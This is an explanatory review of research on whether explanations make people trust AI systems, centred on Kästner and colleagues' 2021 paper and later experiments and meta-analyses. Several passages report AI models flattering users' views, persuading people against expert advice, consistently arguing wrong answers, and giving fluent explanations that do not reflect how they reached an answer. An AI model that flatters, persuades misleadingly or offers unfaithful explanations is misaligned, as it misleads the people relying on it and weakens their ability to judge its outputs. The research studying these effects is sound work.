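# Kästner and colleagues on trust, trustworthiness and explainability in AI

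## Up to 2021: the belief that explanations create trust

An AI system is explainable to a person if that person can come to understand how it works or why it produced a particular output. An explanation that satisfies the engineer who built a credit-scoring model may mean nothing to the applicant who did not get the loan. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that builds methods for explaining AI systems and their outputs. It grew quickly in the late 2010s, when the most accurate machine-learning models had become too complex for anyone to understand by inspection. One of the most common reasons researchers in the field give for wanting explanations is that people who understand a system will be more willing to trust it.

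In 2021 six philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists at Saarland University in Germany disputed this. In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Lena Kästner, Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar, Astrid Schomäcker, Timo Speith and Sarah Sterz (2021) argued that psychological experiments did not support the belief, and that designers should aim first at systems that deserve trust. They presented the paper at a new workshop on requirements engineering for explainable systems, part of the IEEE's 2021 requirements engineering conference, held online that September. Speith was also one of the workshop's organisers. Brunotte, Chazette and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Welcome to the First International Workshop on Requirements Engineering for Explainable Systems* that they wanted to bring requirements engineers together with the other communities already working on explainability.

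Part of the funding came from "Explainable Intelligent Systems", a project of philosophers, computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers at Saarland and TU Dortmund. The Volkswagen Foundation's record of *Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS)* lists a grant of about €1.86 million for the three years from May 2021. The project's publicity relied on the belief that the paper later questioned. TU Dortmund University's *New Collaborative Project on AI Decisions* includes the question of how explainability fosters trust, which seems to assume that it does. In Saarland University's *How does artificial intelligence make decisions?*, Kästner says, "Only if we understand why such systems make certain decisions can we trust them". This is consistent with the paper if it is about when trust is reasonable, but it is easy to read as a prediction about how people will behave.

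### Why engineers wanted the belief to be true

Requirements engineering is the part of software development that determines what a system must do and what qualities it must have. Its practitioners distinguish functional requirements, such as sending an invoice, from non-functional ones, such as doing so quickly, securely, and in a way the user can follow. By 2021, several of them, including Langer and Speith, had proposed treating explainability as a non-functional requirement.

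Trust is hard to specify as a software requirement because it is a person's attitude towards a system, and it depends on that person's temperament, experience and mood as well as on the software. A team cannot program it in or check for it in the code. Explainability seems easier, since the team can add an explanation to each output and check that it is there. If explanations reliably produced trust, the team could build trust by requiring explanations.

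The assumption behind this substitution is that explainability is a suitable means of making stakeholders trust a system. Kästner and colleagues named it the explainability-trust hypothesis. A stakeholder is anyone who builds, uses, oversees or regulates the system, or is affected by its outputs. One failed explanation does not refute the hypothesis, because a means can be suitable without working every time. Repeated failures in ordinary conditions would count against it if there were no way of telling in advance which explanations will work.

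The assumption that explanations create trust was common in the literature the paper cites. In 2016 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, one of the first popular methods for explaining a model's individual predictions. They called such explanations "an important aspect in getting humans to trust and use machine learning effectively", provided the explanations are faithful and intelligible. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that for robots that work alongside people, the ability to explain "holds the key" to acceptance. At the same workshop as Kästner and colleagues, Langer, Baum and colleagues (2021) observed in *Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems* that national and international guidelines treat explainability as a central facet of trustworthy AI.

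Some authors were more careful and wrote of "appropriate" trust. The idea comes from older research on automation. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) explain in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that a person's trust is appropriate when it matches how well the system performs. People may rely on a system when it is mistaken (overtrust) or ignore it when it is right (disuse). An explanation can help with either problem by showing whether a prediction rests on good or bad grounds. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin knew this, and gave an example in which an explanation exposes a spurious connection behind a model's decision. Yet when they summed up the benefit of explanations in general terms, they wrote of getting people to trust.

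The difference between the two formulations affects how to interpret the experiments. An explanation that leads someone to abandon a bad system succeeds by the standard of appropriate trust but fails by that of the explainability-trust hypothesis.

### The experiments available in 2021

Doubts about the hypothesis predate the XAI boom. In 2008 Cramer and colleagues tested a program that recommended works of art. They found that telling users why it had chosen a work made them more willing to accept the recommendation but did not make them trust the program more. Kästner and colleagues relied mainly on newer studies.

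One of these, *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016), begins with an anecdote about a university class whose students noticed that some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. The students calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical correction, but became upset again when the instructor announced both the original and the corrected grades. Kizilcec recreated the situation in an online course where learners graded one another's essays and an algorithm corrected the grades for harsh, lenient or unreliable graders. Kizilcec randomly varied how much 103 learners were told. Thirty-nine saw only their final grade, 34 also read a short account of the correction, and 30 read the account and saw the raw grades with the adjustments.

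Overall, the amount of explanation made no difference to trust. It did make a difference among disappointed learners, whose grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves. On a scale from 0 to 6, their trust averaged 3.02 when they saw only the grade, 3.72 when the procedure was also explained, and 2.77 when they were shown the raw grades as well. Contented learners, who got roughly the grade they expected, averaged 4.18, 3.70 and 3.89 respectively. Kizilcec concluded that designers should aim for a moderate amount of transparency, but the evidence that a moderate amount is best is rather thin. The sample is small when divided into six groups, and the pairwise tests compare disappointed with contented learners at each level of transparency but don't compare the levels with each other.

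A larger experiment varied the quality of the system as well as the explanation. For *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) recruited 327 people online, 286 of whom gave usable answers, and asked them to imagine moderating a company's social media page. Each participant first sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive. They then sorted the same 15 again, thinking they were only similar tweets, while looking at the labels a classifier had assigned. The classifier was right 97% of the time for some participants, 76% for others and 3% for the rest. Papenmeier and colleagues had trained the 3% classifier on reversed labels.

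When there was an explanation, it consisted of four highlighted words per tweet. In the high-fidelity version, these were the words that had driven the classifier's decision. Fidelity means how accurately an explanation represents the model. The researchers checked it by giving the classifier only the highlighted words, and it gave the same verdict as on the full tweet at least 97% of the time. In the low-fidelity version, the highlighted words were random.

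Papenmeier and colleagues measured trust with a 19-item questionnaire and by counting how often participants replaced their own correct label with a wrong one from the classifier, as a share of the times they could have done so. The table gives the average questionnaire score for each condition, with that share in brackets.

| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Random words |
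|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 (6%) | 2.7 (36%) | 2.7 (17%) |
| 76% | 2.6 (11%) | 2.6 (12%) | 2.2 (13%) |
| 3% | 2.0 (9%) | 1.9 (7%) | 2.0 (7%) |

People reported more trust in accurate classifiers than in inaccurate ones, whatever the explanation. Explanations did not raise reported trust in any of the classifiers. With the best classifier, both random and faithful words lowered it. With the middling one, random words lowered it and faithful words made no difference. Reported trust in the bad classifier was low throughout.

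The figures in brackets complicate this. People who saw faithful explanations from the best classifier reported less trust than people who saw none, but they followed its mistakes about six times as often. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people pay attention when they answer the questionnaire but not when they do the labelling task. They cite a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people complied with a request more often if it came with a reason, even an empty one. This explanation may be right, but the classifier was 97% accurate, so each participant had only about one chance to be misled. With some thirty people in each condition, perhaps ten people account for the gap. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous and ask for the measure to be validated. If the effect is real, it is uncomfortable for both sides of the dispute,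 because the explanations would have increased reliance where reliance was a mistake.

The third experiment came partly from the Saarland group, with Langer among its authors. Schlicker, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *What to expect from opening up ‘black boxes’?*, asked 209 healthcare professionals to imagine that someone had refused their request for holiday. In half of the scenarios a human scheduler made the decision, and in the other half an automated one did. Participants got either no reason, a reason that appealed to equality, or a reason that appealed to equity. In research on fairness at work, equality usually means the same for everybody, and equity means a share in proportion to what each person has put in.

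Participants felt that the human treated them with more respect and gave them more of a say, and that the machine was more consistent. They also rated informational justice, which is roughly whether people feel they have received a proper account of a decision. These ratings were lower when the human scheduler gave no reason, but not when the automated scheduler gave none. People seem to have expected an explanation from a person but not to have missed one from a machine, at least in a scenario they were only imagining.

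Kästner and colleagues also cite two studies in which trust did go up. In the work on robots mentioned above (published version 2019), Chakraborti and colleagues had 27 participants act as commander of a search-and-rescue robot, using an out-of-date map. The robot proposed a route, and participants judged whether it was the best available or only good enough. They could ask for an explanation, which corrected their map, in exchange for a small deduction from their score. Most judged the routes correctly after seeing an explanation, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the study.

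This is weak support for the hypothesis. Every participant could ask for explanations, so there was no comparison group without explanations, and the robot never proposed a route it could not carry out. Trust might have grown just as much if participants had only watched the robot work competently.

Nagulendra and Vassileva (2015), in *Providing awareness, explanation and control of personalized filtering*, built a display for a social network that showed users which posts the site's filter was hiding from them, sorted by friend and by topic. Users could drag a friend or topic into a bubble to let the posts through, or out of it to block them. Nagulendra and Vassileva report that the display can increase trust in the system. But the display both explained the filter and let users control it, so the trust may have come from the control.

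### How much the evidence on fairness counts

Several of the negative findings are not strictly about trust. Schlicker and colleagues measured perceived justice. Kizilcec's trust score is the average of learners' answers to four questions, about how well they understood the grading, how fair and how accurate they found it, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. None of these questions was about trust in the algorithm. The question about understanding is a further problem, because an explanation that helps learners understand the grading will raise the "trust" score even if their confidence in the system has not changed.

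Fairness is a defensible but imperfect stand-in for trust. Organisational psychologists have long linked fair treatment with trust, and Kästner and colleagues cite a longitudinal study by Colquitt and Rodell (2011) that relates the two. But a nurse can think a scheduling program is fair and still not trust it to keep the ward staffed. The study of refused holidays is therefore indirect evidence about trust at best, and Kizilcec's falls between indirect and direct evidence. Of the three studies, only Papenmeier and colleagues' used direct questions about people's trust in the system.

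This makes the case against the hypothesis weaker than it looks from the number of studies, but it does little to support the hypothesis. The most direct test available found no gain in reported trust under any of its conditions, and both favourable studies leave open whether the explanations caused the effect. An engineer who proposes to specify explanations in place of trust needs positive evidence that explanations create trust, and in 2021 there was little of it.

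### Why an explanation may fail to raise trust

Kästner and colleagues offer three reasons for the mixed results. The simplest is that a person may already trust the system as much as they can, so no explanation could increase their trust. This must happen sometimes, but it does not explain much in the experiments above. Kizilcec's contented learners, whose trust did not vary with the amount of explanation, averaged around 4 on a scale with a maximum of 6, so their trust could have risen.

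An explanation can also reveal a fault. A user who sees that a classifier flagged a tweet because of an innocent word has good reason to trust the classifier less. Cramer and colleagues suspected that transparency had also shown users the limits of their art recommender, which could have cancelled out any goodwill it earned. Papenmeier and colleagues give a similar account of their most accurate classifier. It relied on statistical associations between words, while participants expected it to reason much as they did, and the highlighting showed them that it did not. Whether this was a fault is debatable, since the classifier was nearly always right. But trust fell because the explanation revealed something about the model, and a designer who wanted only to raise trust would have had a motive to hide it.

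The remaining reason is that people may be unable to understand or use an explanation. Kizilcec's results for the fullest disclosure fit this, since learners who saw the raw grades as well as the account of the procedure rated their own understanding lower than learners who saw only the account. Kizilcec also considers the possibility that the extra figures drew attention back to the disappointing grade, and the experiment cannot separate the two readings.

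These reasons call for different remedies. A clearer explanation might help the confused learner. It would not increase the trust of someone who already trusts the system completely, and it would reduce trust in a faulty system by exposing the fault.

Kästner and colleagues accept that some explanations may raise some people's trust in some settings, and they do not claim that explanations usually backfire. But they argue against taking the general hypothesis for granted. They conclude that developers who want people to trust a system should not specify explainability in place of trust, "at least according to current research".

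## 2021: the argument for building trustworthy systems first

Kästner and colleagues separate two motives for wanting people to trust AI. A company that sells diagnostic software wants doctors to trust it because they won't buy it otherwise. Anything that raises trust serves this motive, even if the software is bad. A society that depends on the software wants people to trust it if it is reliable and not to trust it if it isn't. Since trust is worth having for society only when the system deserves it, designers need an account of what makes a system deserve trust.

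### What makes a system trustworthy

Definition 1 in the paper relates a system S to a stakeholder H and a context C. S is trustworthy to H in C if and only if

- (a) S works properly in C, and
- (b) H would be justified in believing (a) if H came to believe it.

"Works properly" is deliberately vague. It can include more than the written specification, such as fairness that nobody thought to specify. A program that ranks job applicants could pass every test in its contract and still fail to work properly because it marks women down.

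The vagueness causes a problem for the statistical tools that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A controversy over one of them, COMPAS, led researchers to develop formal measures of fairness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on such tools, explain that no tool can satisfy all these measures at once, except in unusual circumstances. When two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool cannot be right equally often about the people it flags in each group and also have equal rates of false alarms and misses in both. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a court's tool and still disagree about whether it works properly.

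Condition (b) does not require H to believe anything. Philosophers distinguish having a justification for a belief from holding it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, Alice's evidence may justify her in believing that house prices will rise, even if she has not yet drawn any conclusion from it. Similarly, a system can be trustworthy to someone who has never thought about it, or who refuses to believe that it works.

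The conditional rules people out only if it concerns the grounds they already have for believing (a). Someone with no evidence today might read a thorough test report tomorrow and justifiably come to believe (a). If that were enough, any well-documented system would be trustworthy to anyone able to read the documents.

Kästner and colleagues use an internalist notion of justification, on which whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the person who holds it. The philosopher Laurence BonJour illustrated the idea in 1980 with Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence of his gift. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Internalists say that his belief is unjustified because he can't point to any reason for it. Some externalists, who think that facts outside a person's awareness can help to justify a belief, say that it is justified.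 A user with only a hunch that a system works is in much the same position as Norman, even if the hunch is right.

### The judge, the driver and the oncologist

In one of the paper's cases, a judge trusts a racist system used in court. Such a system does not work properly there, so (a) fails and the judge's trust is unwarranted. It would be unwarranted even if the judge had respectable evidence in the system's favour.

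In another example, an elderly driver distrusts a navigation system despite knowing that it is reliable. Both conditions hold, so the system is trustworthy to the driver. Kästner and colleagues call the absence of trust in such a case "failed trust".

Someone can know that a device works and still not trust it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, an influential review that the paper cites, treat trust as an attitude shaped by both beliefs and emotion. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, add that trusting a system means accepting vulnerability to what it does. The driver may know that the directions are nearly always right but be unwilling to rely on them on an unfamiliar road.

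In the remaining case, a cancer detector works properly. Its engineer has good grounds for believing so, but his friend, an oncologist, has none. The detector is therefore trustworthy to the engineer but not to the oncologist. This departs from ordinary usage, in which whether a thing is trustworthy doesn't depend on who is judging it.

The verdict on the oncologist also depends on what the two friends have told each other. For its notion of justification, the paper cites an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. In one of that version's examples, someone learns from another person that geese have landed in a park. The testimony justifies the belief, and the believer can recall the testimony on reflection. If the engineer has told the oncologist that the detector passed its tests, the oncologist seems to have a similar justification, even without an explanation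 of how the detector works. Philosophers took up this possibility in the following years.

### Warranted trust as a matter of causes

Jacovi and colleagues call a model trustworthy if it can keep a particular "contract", meaning whatever people trust it to do. They require the contract to be explicit, whereas Kästner and colleagues don't specify what "works properly" means. Engineers can test a model against an explicit contract, but the contract covers only what somebody thought to include.

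This definition has no equivalent of condition (b). It takes the person into account through what caused their trust. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness caused it, and the test is whether changing how well the model fulfils its contract would change the trust. Suppose a user trusts an accurate model because of its attractive interface. The user would go on trusting it if its predictions got worse, so Jacovi and colleagues call this trust unwarranted, even though the model is trustworthy.

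Definition 1 gives the same result if the interface is the user's only evidence, because (b) then fails. The two accounts differ about a user who has read a convincing test report but trusts the model because of how it looks. This trust doesn't rest on the good grounds available, so it is unwarranted by the causal test. But the model is trustworthy to this user by Definition 1, so the trust is not unwarranted in the Saarland group's sense. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) follows the causal definition, so it allows that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

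The causal test has the advantage that researchers can run it. The experiment with the tweet classifiers came close to doing so. People reported less trust in the less accurate classifiers, so at least some of the trust in the best one was warranted in this sense.

### Why trustworthiness should come first

Kästner and colleagues want systems that are both trustworthy and trusted. They give three reasons for working on trustworthiness first: designers have more control over it, its consequences are morally better, and trust built on it lasts.

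*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports an experiment that gives some support to the practical reason, control. In it, 407 people decided whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts. With some participants the assistant was warm, using greetings, praise and emojis, and with some it drew analogies from their work or hobbies. Each feature on its own made the assistant less persuasive, and using both was no more persuasive than using neither, contrary to what a designer might expect. Neither feature had a detectable effect on how often people changed their decision.

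Other ways of winning users over do work. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated answers that flattered their existing views about 9% higher in quality than answers that did not. A quality rating is not quite the same as trust, but sellers would still want a higher one. Designers evidently have some control over how users see a system, including through methods that society would rather they did not use.

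Designers also have limited control over trustworthiness. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Computer Weekly, warns that the behaviour of general-purpose models is often hard to predict, "even for developers". And (b) depends on what each stakeholder knows, which designers can influence but not determine. The practical reason is therefore most convincing for the first condition and for systems with a narrow task, such as navigation.

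The moral reason compares what happens when trust and trustworthiness come apart. People who trust a bad system act on its mistakes, whereas people who distrust a good one miss a benefit. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a judge working alone makes the wrong decision in 15% of cases. A good tool errs in 5%, but the judge distrusts it and follows it in only a fifth of cases. A bad tool errs in 20%, and the judge follows it in nine tenths. If the judge's choice of when to follow a tool is unrelated to the difficulty of the case, the overall error rates are:

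- good tool, rarely followed: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 15% = 13%
- bad tool, usually followed: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 15% = 19.5%

The good tool does better, as the moral reason predicts. But it cuts errors by only two percentage points, when it could have cut them by ten, to 5%. Four fifths of the possible benefit is lost because of a lack of trust.

With these figures, no level of trust can make the judge do worse with the good tool than without it, or better with the bad one. The comparison changes if both tools are better than the judge. If a mediocre tool errs in 10% of cases and the judge follows it nine times out of ten, the overall error rate is 10.5%, which is lower than with the excellent tool that the judge mostly ignores. So the moral reason is a strong argument for making sure that a system is better than whatever it replaces, but a much weaker one for perfecting the system while neglecting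 whether anyone will use it.

In practice, judges follow risk tools selectively. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a tool in Virginia that would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had adhered to it. Judges often departed from its recommendations, which avoided some of its potential harm but also lost some of its potential benefit. They also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. Such selective trust can make a court's decisions unfair even when the tool is fair.

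Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report the first randomised field trial of a risk tool in court. Judges who received the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of the control group. Researchers who analysed the trial found that the tool alone misclassified more defendants than the judges did, so there may have been no benefit to gain from following it. The trial therefore does not show that trust in a good tool is useless.

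According to the sustainability reason, people will stop trusting a bad system once they have used it. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) supports this. As few as five badly calibrated predictions, such as confident mistakes, lowered users' trust over many later interactions.

However, users must be able to notice the mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. They instructed some assistants to always argue for the right answer during the first four conversations, and others to always argue for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went on to accept the helpful assistant's advice 67% of the time and the unhelpful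 one's 21%. Without this feedback, participants accepted the helpful assistant's advice no more often than the unhelpful one's (38% versus 48%).

Even feedback did not always protect people from bad advice. The first of the four experiments ended with a question on which participants had been unsure of their answer. An assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of them. Jones and colleagues also found that reliance tended to start high and fall with evidence of error, rather than grow as an assistant proved reliable. If that is typical, a trustworthy system mostly keeps the trust people gave it at the start.

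The sustainability reason is therefore weakest where feedback is rare, as in courts. If a judge jails someone because a tool predicted they would commit a crime, nobody can find out whether they would have, so the judge in the paper's example could keep trusting the racist system for years.

### How explanations enter the argument

None of these reasons involves explanations, which are relevant to (b). An accurate explanation helps a person understand how a system reaches its outputs. They can then judge whether it does so sensibly, which can give them an accessible reason to believe that it works properly. The oncologist would gain such a reason by learning that the detector responds to features of the tumour and not to the make of the scanner.

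Kästner and colleagues call this a point of epistemology rather than psychology, since it concerns what people would be justified in believing, regardless of how they then feel. The experiments in which explanations failed to raise trust therefore don't count against it. The elderly driver, for example, is fully justified but still does not trust the navigation system.

The requirement that explanations be accurate is hard to reconcile with internalism about justification. Internalists hold that two people whose minds are alike in the relevant respects are justified in believing the same things. Someone who receives a plausible but false explanation could be in the same internal state as someone who receives a true one, and would then be equally justified. A false explanation could therefore apparently make a good system trustworthy to a person who has misunderstood how it works, though it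 would not make a bad system trustworthy, because (a) would still fail. To avoid this result, (b) would have to require real understanding, which depends partly on facts outside the person's mind.

An accurate explanation may also be useless to the person who receives it. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a person must understand how a model reasons and have some idea of how it should reason. A layperson can follow a small decision tree for a specialist task without being able to tell whether its rules make sense. An oncologist is better able than a patient to gain a justification from an explanation of the cancer detector.

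A larger gap separates the case for trustworthiness from the case for explainability. The moral reason rests mainly on (a), while explanations help with (b). In the invented example, the error rates depended on how good each tool was and how often the judge followed it, not on whether the judge could justify following it, so a tool that gave no explanations would have produced the same figures.

One way to close the gap is to assume that explanations lead people to follow good tools more often and bad ones less often, which would reduce errors in both halves of the example. This assumption is about how people respond to explanations, so it needs psychological evidence.

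Explanations could also help a system to work properly. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time overall, but more often in some kinds of cases than in others. An explanation that shows where the model is more accurate lets the user rely on it in those cases and ignore it in the rest. Developers can also use explanations to find and correct faults. This is a good argument for giving explanations to people who can act on them, but it does not show that everyone a system affects needs one.

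### Advice to requirements engineers

Kästner and colleagues advise requirements engineers not to confuse trust with trustworthiness. They still recommend that engineers who want a trustworthy system consider explainability, which "might be very helpful".

Under Definition 1, the requirement "The detector shall be trustworthy" is incomplete because it specifies neither a person nor a context. A fuller requirement might set a maximum error rate on a particular hospital's scans and list the evidence its oncologists will receive. A requirement about trust would have to be about the oncologists themselves, for example how often they accept the detector's correct results, so a system could meet either requirement without meeting the other.

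The paper ends by calling for more empirical research on how explainability, trustworthiness and trust are related. Its argument leaves open whether people who acquire good grounds for trusting a system come to trust it, and whether people who learn of its faults stop trusting it. Definition 1 makes part of this research difficult. Experimenters can measure trust with a questionnaire and a system's errors with a test set, but neither shows whether a person would be justified in believing that the system works. To study this, researchers would first have to agree on what counts as sufficient grounds, and for whom.

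## 2022 to 2026: what later studies found about explanations and trust

Kästner and colleagues suggested a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many studies, to find out how explanations and trust are related. Atf and Lewis published one four years later, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (2025). They started from 1,305 records and kept 90 studies.

### The average link

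Atf and Lewis found a correlation of 0.196 between the explainability of AI systems and people's trust in them, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squared, this means that explainability is associated with about 4% of the variation in trust. The rest is associated with other factors, such as the system's accuracy, the task and the person's temperament.

The figure comes from a random-effects model, which assumes that the true correlation differs from study to study and estimates its average. The 95% interval for that average runs from 0.174 to 0.218, so chance alone is a very unlikely explanation for the link. The interval doesn't show how much the correlation varies between studies, and about 78% of the variation in their results reflected real differences rather than chance (the I² statistic). A rough calculation from these figures, assuming 60 to 90 studies of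 similar size, puts the true correlation in most settings between about 0 and 0.4, so a designer can't use the average to predict how explanations will affect trust in a particular product.

Atf and Lewis call the link moderate in their abstract but weak in the text. "Weak" is closer to how psychologists usually describe a correlation of this size. They say they excluded qualitative studies but count 30 of them. Interviews don't produce correlations, so it is unclear how many studies went into the average. They also leave out generative AI, the kind most people now use. A correlation does not show what causes what, since people who already like a system may also find it easier to understand.

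Even so, there is now some positive evidence that explanations and trust go together, whereas there was little in 2021. The average correlation is above zero, but it is weak and the results vary widely. This does not contradict Kästner and colleagues, since such results would be expected if explanations raise trust only in some settings. An engineer who specified explanations in place of trust would be relying on something that accounts for 4% of the variation in trust.

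Reviews that describe studies without pooling their results give a similar impression. In 2023, Visser and colleagues called the evidence mixed and inconclusive. The systematic review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* covers 20 papers on explainability, with an average of 285 participants. In several of them, explanations raised trust and reliance, particularly when heatmaps helped people with complicated visual tasks. In others, explanations increased people's mental effort, slowed them down or left their trust unchanged.

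### Whether explanations improve decisions

More trust is an improvement only if people place it well, and better decisions would be one sign that they do. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled 33 studies that measured how well people made decisions. All 33 used classification tasks, where researchers could count the correct answers.

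People who had both AI advice and an explanation did much better than people who had no help, by an average of 0.52 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread). That difference includes the benefit of the advice itself. To isolate the effect of the explanations, Haag compared people who had advice and an explanation with people who had only the advice, about 7,700 in all. The difference was then 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.16. This means that the average person with an explanation did better than about 54% of those with only the advice, where 50% would mean no benefit.

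Even 0.09 may be an overestimate. Haag graded the studies by how likely flaws in their design or reporting were to distort the results. The gap was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It was 0.11 in the middle group and 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it showed which features had influenced the output, similar cases, or what change in the input would have altered the output.

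Haag's result is about performance, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the correlation with trust. If all of Atf and Lewis's studies had compared equally sized groups with and without explanations, their correlation would amount to a difference in trust of about 0.40 standard deviations, more than four times the improvement in decisions that Haag found. The two sets of studies differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove much, but it is suggestive, because explanations that raised trust in good and bad advice alike would also increase trust more than they improved decisions.

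### Good advice and bad advice

Experiments that vary the quality of the advice as well as the explanation can test this more directly. Markus Langer, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, also worked on one of these experiments. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people rated six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's suitability score from 0 to 100%. Three of the scores agreed with a benchmark the researchers had set in a pilot study, and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how the applicant's work experience, education, final grade, office software skills and English raised or lowered the score.

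Hunsicker and colleagues expected participants to notice that the charts for the bad scores contradicted the CVs, and to reject those scores. One chart had a long negative bar for the final grade and another negative bar for English, although the CV on the same page showed an above-average grade and fluent English. Instead, participants who saw the charts stayed closer to the bad scores than those who did not. The difference was small, about three points out of 100, judging by the correlation in the paper. For accurate scores, the charts made almost no difference.

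Participants' own ratings were on average 27 points away from the bad scores and 15 points away from the accurate ones, so they noticed that something was wrong with the bad scores. But they also moved away from the accurate scores, which will have made some of their ratings worse.

The charts did not change how much participants said they trusted the algorithm. Papenmeier and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between reported trust and behaviour with their best tweet classifier. In both experiments, the researchers would have missed the effect on behaviour if they had used only a questionnaire. Both results are tentative, though. Hunsicker and colleagues found theirs in an exploratory analysis after their main prediction about explanations had failed. They had, however, noted beforehand that explanations might persuade people rather than inform them.

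Explanations from language models have a similar effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers in advance with real chatbots, so they could control whether each answer was right, whether it had an explanation and whether it linked to sources. Every participant saw all the combinations.

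Explanations made people rely more on Theta both when it was right and when it was wrong. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and they reduced reliance on wrong ones. People were less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself than if the answer had no explanation. So a visible flaw in an explanation can protect people from an error, but a model that wrote more consistently would remove this protection without necessarily being right more often.

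*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. In the experiment, 196 people imagined choosing software to recognise handwritten digits. Everyone first compared two programs using only their accuracy figures. One had scored 99% on a first test but 80% on a second, which suggested that it had memorised its examples, and the other had scored 95% and 90%. People trusted the second program more, by 0.70 standard deviations. About half of them then compared two more programs with equal accuracy, using a picture that showed which digits each program classified with less certainty. They again trusted the better program more, by 0.52 standard deviations.

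These participants could tell a better program from a worse one with or without an explanation, and the gap was if anything larger without one. The two comparisons involved different programs, so the experiment can't show whether the pictures helped people place their trust better than plain figures would have.

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) varied both the accuracy of an AI and the explanations it gave. Participants reviewed loan applications with one AI that was right about 90% of the time and another that was right about 65% of the time. They got no explanation, a basic one, a detailed one or one that they could question. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation and 4.22 with the interactive kind. But there were only 15 participants, or about four for each type of explanation, and the paper gives the number of loan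 applications as 5 in one place and 15 in another. The averages also combine the two AIs, so they don't show whether the extra trust went to the more accurate one.

### How an explanation can persuade without informing

Kim and colleagues review several reasons why explanations increase reliance on wrong answers. Many people don't study an explanation closely. They go by how fluent or expert it sounds, or take its presence as a sign that the system is reliable. Those who do read closely may not know enough about the subject to spot a mistake. Hunsicker and colleagues add that an explanation can give people a feeling of understanding. Participants who saw the bar charts rated their understanding of the algorithm at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for the others, yet they were no better at detecting the bad scores.

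A convincing explanation is evidence for an answer only if right answers come with convincing explanations more often than wrong answers do. Suppose that a model gets 80% of questions right and explains all its answers equally convincingly. A reader who is convinced by an explanation should still put the chance that the answer is right at 80%. Contradictions help a little. Of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers, three contained one. If the explanations of right answers never did, a reader who looked for a contradiction and found none could raise the estimate to

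0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 9/12) ≈ 84%.

When a fluent explanation raises a reader's confidence from 80% to 95%, the reader becomes more trusting with almost no additional grounds. Such an explanation does little to meet condition (b) of the 2021 definition, which concerns justification.

Trust can also discourage people from checking the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants could use both the AI's explanation and the evidence behind it. Those who trusted the AI more used the explanation more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less often (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These are only weak correlations, but they suggest that links to sources may not protect people who trust the AI, because those people may not open them.

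In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2023) reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust in AI, 108 of them in connection with transparency and explainability. Many of those 108 papers assume that explanations build trust, but few examine whether the explanations are reliable. Duenser and Douglas warn that explanations designed to foster trust could also be used to manipulate people's beliefs.

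### What language models leave out of their reasoning

The bar charts in the hiring experiment were meant to show what had produced a score. But a chatbot usually explains an answer by giving facts or steps that support it, which may not be what led the model to it. Kim and colleagues point out that companies often train language models on people's preferences, and that people tend to favour longer and more detailed explanations. Such training rewards explanations that appeal to readers, whether or not they describe how the model arrived at its answer.

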